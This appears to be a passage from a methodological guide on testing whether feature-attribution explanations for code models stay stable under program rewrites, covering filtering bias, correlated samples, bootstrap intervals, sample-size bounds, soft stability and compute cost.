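Models do much better when they receive both versions of a short program to compare. Saghatchian and colleagues found that in 99.69% of cases, Qwen3-235B could tell whether the two versions behaved the same. When the behaviour differed, GPT-OSS-120B identified the responsible edit 97.07% of the time. Mistral-Small-24B correctly judged whether the behaviour was the same for 94.71% of pairs, but found the responsible edit in only 54.44% of the pairs that differed. A correct change in the verdict therefore doesn't prove that the model relied on the edited code, so the tester should use ablation on these pairs too.

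*An Empirical Study on Capability of Large Language Models in Understanding Code Semantics* (Nguyen, Vu and colleagues, 2024) describes a test on a Java method called `belowZero`, which returns true if an account balance ever becomes negative. The small language model phi-2 summarised the method correctly, and SHAP linked the word "negative" in the summary to the condition `if (balance < 0)`. The researchers then removed the condition, so that the method returned true after the first transaction. phi-2 still described the method as checking for a total below zero, and SHAP now linked the word "zero" to the method's name and other tokens.

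This looks like a real change in what the model relied on, since the condition was gone. But the two explanations are for different words in different summaries, and Nguyen and colleagues did not rerun SHAP or remove the method's name. Renaming `belowZero` in both versions would be a simple check.

Their wider experiment suggests that the problem was common in models from 2024 and earlier. Across four models, summaries were about 90% similar in meaning to the originals whether the edits were harmless or changed the program's behaviour. For a model like this, a stable explanation after a harmless edit is weak evidence about the explainer.

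### The trap of keeping only unchanged outputs

Researchers often discard rewritten copies whose predicted label changed. *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?* (Vascotto, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work that requires this in stability tests. But the remaining copies come mostly from functions whose predicted label rarely changes when they are rewritten.

This can make a harsh edit look gentler than a mild one. Suppose that 100 functions are easy for the classifier and 100 are hard. After either edit, explanations change by 0.02 on the easy functions and by 0.20 on the hard ones, so the true average is 0.11 for both edits. The mild edit leaves the output unchanged for 95 easy and 50 hard functions, and the harsh edit for 95 easy and 20 hard ones. After the filter, the averages are

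$$\frac{95\times0.02+50\times0.20}{145}\approx0.08\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{95\times0.02+20\times0.20}{115}\approx0.05$$

The harsh edit appears to disturb the explanations less only because it removed more of the hard functions from the comparison.

Nguyen and colleagues asked DeepSeek-Coder to suggest names for Java methods. After they renamed the variables, the model suggested the same name in 34% of cases. The share was 72% after they converted loops or reordered parameters, and 80% after they swapped the branches of `if` statements. A filter that keeps only methods whose suggested name stayed the same would therefore keep more than twice as many for the other edits as for renaming.

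Reporting results for all copies alongside the filtered ones, as in the example above, makes the problem visible. Comparing two operations only on functions whose output stayed the same under both is fairer, but the result then applies only to functions for which the model's output is stable.

The same issue can affect comparisons between models. In *Do Large Code Models Understand Programming Concepts?*, Hooda, Christodorescu and colleagues (2024) discarded problems that a model failed both before and after an edit, because these reveal little about the edit's effect. Each model therefore had its own set of problems, and a weaker model's set was probably easier.

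### The trap of counting every rewrite as independent

The example has 1,000 renamed copies but only 200 functions. If the explanation of `mean` is fragile, it will probably change under each of the five renamings, so the fifth copy adds much less information than a new function would. All five comparisons also use the same explanations of the original, so an unlucky run on the original affects all of them.

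If $n$ functions have $m$ copies each, and $\rho$ is the correlation between the results for two copies of one function, the effective sample size is

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{nm}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

With a correlation of 0.6, the 1,000 copies provide as much information as 1,000/3.4, or about 294, independent ones. Suppose the excess change after renaming has a standard deviation of 0.25 across copies. The 95% interval around the average of 0.06 is then about 0.03 to 0.09. Treating all 1,000 copies as independent would incorrectly narrow it to about 0.04 to 0.08.

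The tester doesn't need to know $\rho$. A bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the data to estimate the uncertainty, gives the interval directly if it draws complete functions:

1. Draw 200 functions at random from the 200, allowing repeats.
2. Include all copies and explanations of each function drawn, as many times as it was drawn.
3. Calculate the average excess change for each operation.
4. Repeat this 2,000 times, and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the averages.

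A dataset can have many program pairs but few programs. *SCRBench* contains 67,658 pairs from only 418 programs, or about 162 pairs per program. Functions can also be related. *PatchCon*'s dataset has 4,314 pairs of functions from 2,073 reported vulnerabilities, and fixes for the same vulnerability may resemble each other. In that case, the tester should resample by vulnerability instead of by function.

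### How many functions to test

Many testers also want a stability rate, such as the share of renamed functions whose highest-scoring token stays the same. To estimate such a rate within $\varepsilon$ with probability $1-\delta$, it is enough to have

$$N\ge\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

independent samples. For a margin of 0.05 at 95% confidence, this is ln(40)/(2 × 0.05²), or about 738. The formula holds whatever the true rate is, so it is cautious. The usual normal approximation needs at most 385. If the tester wants all four operations to fall within the margin at once with 95% confidence, $\delta$ has to be divided by four, and the cautious formula gives 1,016.

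The 1,000 renamed copies in the example don't meet the requirement of 738 independent samples, because they come from only 200 functions. With 200 samples, the formula guarantees a margin of 0.096. A better design for estimating the rate would use 738 functions and one copy of each per operation. It needs 738 × 5 = 3,690 inputs including the originals, fewer than the 4,200 in the example. Five copies per function help measure how much the result depends on the particular name or wording the tester chose.

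A related formula helps with checking edits by hand. If a person inspects $N$ randomly chosen edits and finds no mistakes, the error rate is at most $\varepsilon$ with confidence $1-\delta$, provided that

$$N\ge\frac{\ln\delta}{\ln(1-\varepsilon)}$$

Finding no errors in 59 edits puts an upper limit of 5% on the error rate at 95% confidence. Hort and colleagues inspected at most 20 results per transformation, so even if they had found no errors, the upper limit would be about 14%.

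### Soft stability

Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, use both formulas to answer a different question. They start with the tokens that an explainer selected, add a few others from the same input, and check whether the model's prediction stays the same. Their stability rate is

$$\tau_r=\Pr_{\alpha'\sim\Delta_r(\alpha)}\big[f(x_{\alpha'})\text{ and }f(x_{\alpha})\text{ give the same label}\big]$$

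Here $\alpha$ is the set of selected tokens, $x_\alpha$ is the input with all other tokens masked, and $\Delta_r(\alpha)$ contains every set formed by adding at most $r$ tokens to $\alpha$. An explanation is hard-stable if no such addition changes the label. Soft stability measures how often the label stays the same across these additions.

Suppose an explainer selects `/` and `len` in `mean`. With $r=1$, there are 22 sets: the original selection and the 21 sets that add one other token to it. If only adding "average" changes the label, the rate is 21/22, or 95%. With $r=2$, there are 232 sets, and if the label changes whenever "average" is present, the rate falls to 211/232, or 91%.

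Longer inputs have too many sets to check them all, so Jin and colleagues sample sets at random. With 738 samples, they can estimate the rate for one explanation to within 0.05 at 95% confidence. The samples are independent because a computer draws each set separately, whereas five renamings of one function are related however the tester chooses them.

Jin and colleagues tested LIME, SHAP, integrated gradients and two other methods, one of which selected features at random. On images, LIME and SHAP had the highest stability rates. On tweets classified by RoBERTa, the methods were harder to tell apart. The procedure works with any explainer and leaves the model unchanged, but it never rewrites the input, so an explanation could have a perfect soft stability rate and still highlight different tokens after someone renames a variable.

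### Computing cost

The repeated explanations require most of the computation. For a 500-token function, KernelSHAP needs about 3,048 model calls per explanation, according to the formula from Khati and colleagues. The 12,600 explanations in the example therefore take 38.4 million calls. The CodeBERT-based detector in *PatchCon* takes about 23 milliseconds per function on one graphics processor, so the test would run for about ten days at one call at a time. Processing several inputs together would shorten this. With a commercial language model, the same number of calls would use about 19 billion input tokens.

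The tester can cut the total from 12,600 explanations to 6,200 by doing three runs for each original and for one copy per operation, and a single run for each of the remaining 3,200 copies. This assumes that the noise is similar for all five copies of a function. Scoring lines instead of tokens saves less than one might expect, because 2,048 of the 2,128 calls for a 40-line function don't depend on the number of units.

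Integrated gradients takes much less compute than KernelSHAP. It needs no reruns, and even at 300 steps per explanation, the 4,200 inputs take 1.26 million model runs, each with a gradient. Cross-ablation adds little compute with either explainer, since removing one token from both versions of a function takes two more model calls. A tester with limited compute can therefore run integrated gradients on all the functions and KernelSHAP on a random subset, but would need to calculate the noise floor and excess change separately for each explainer.
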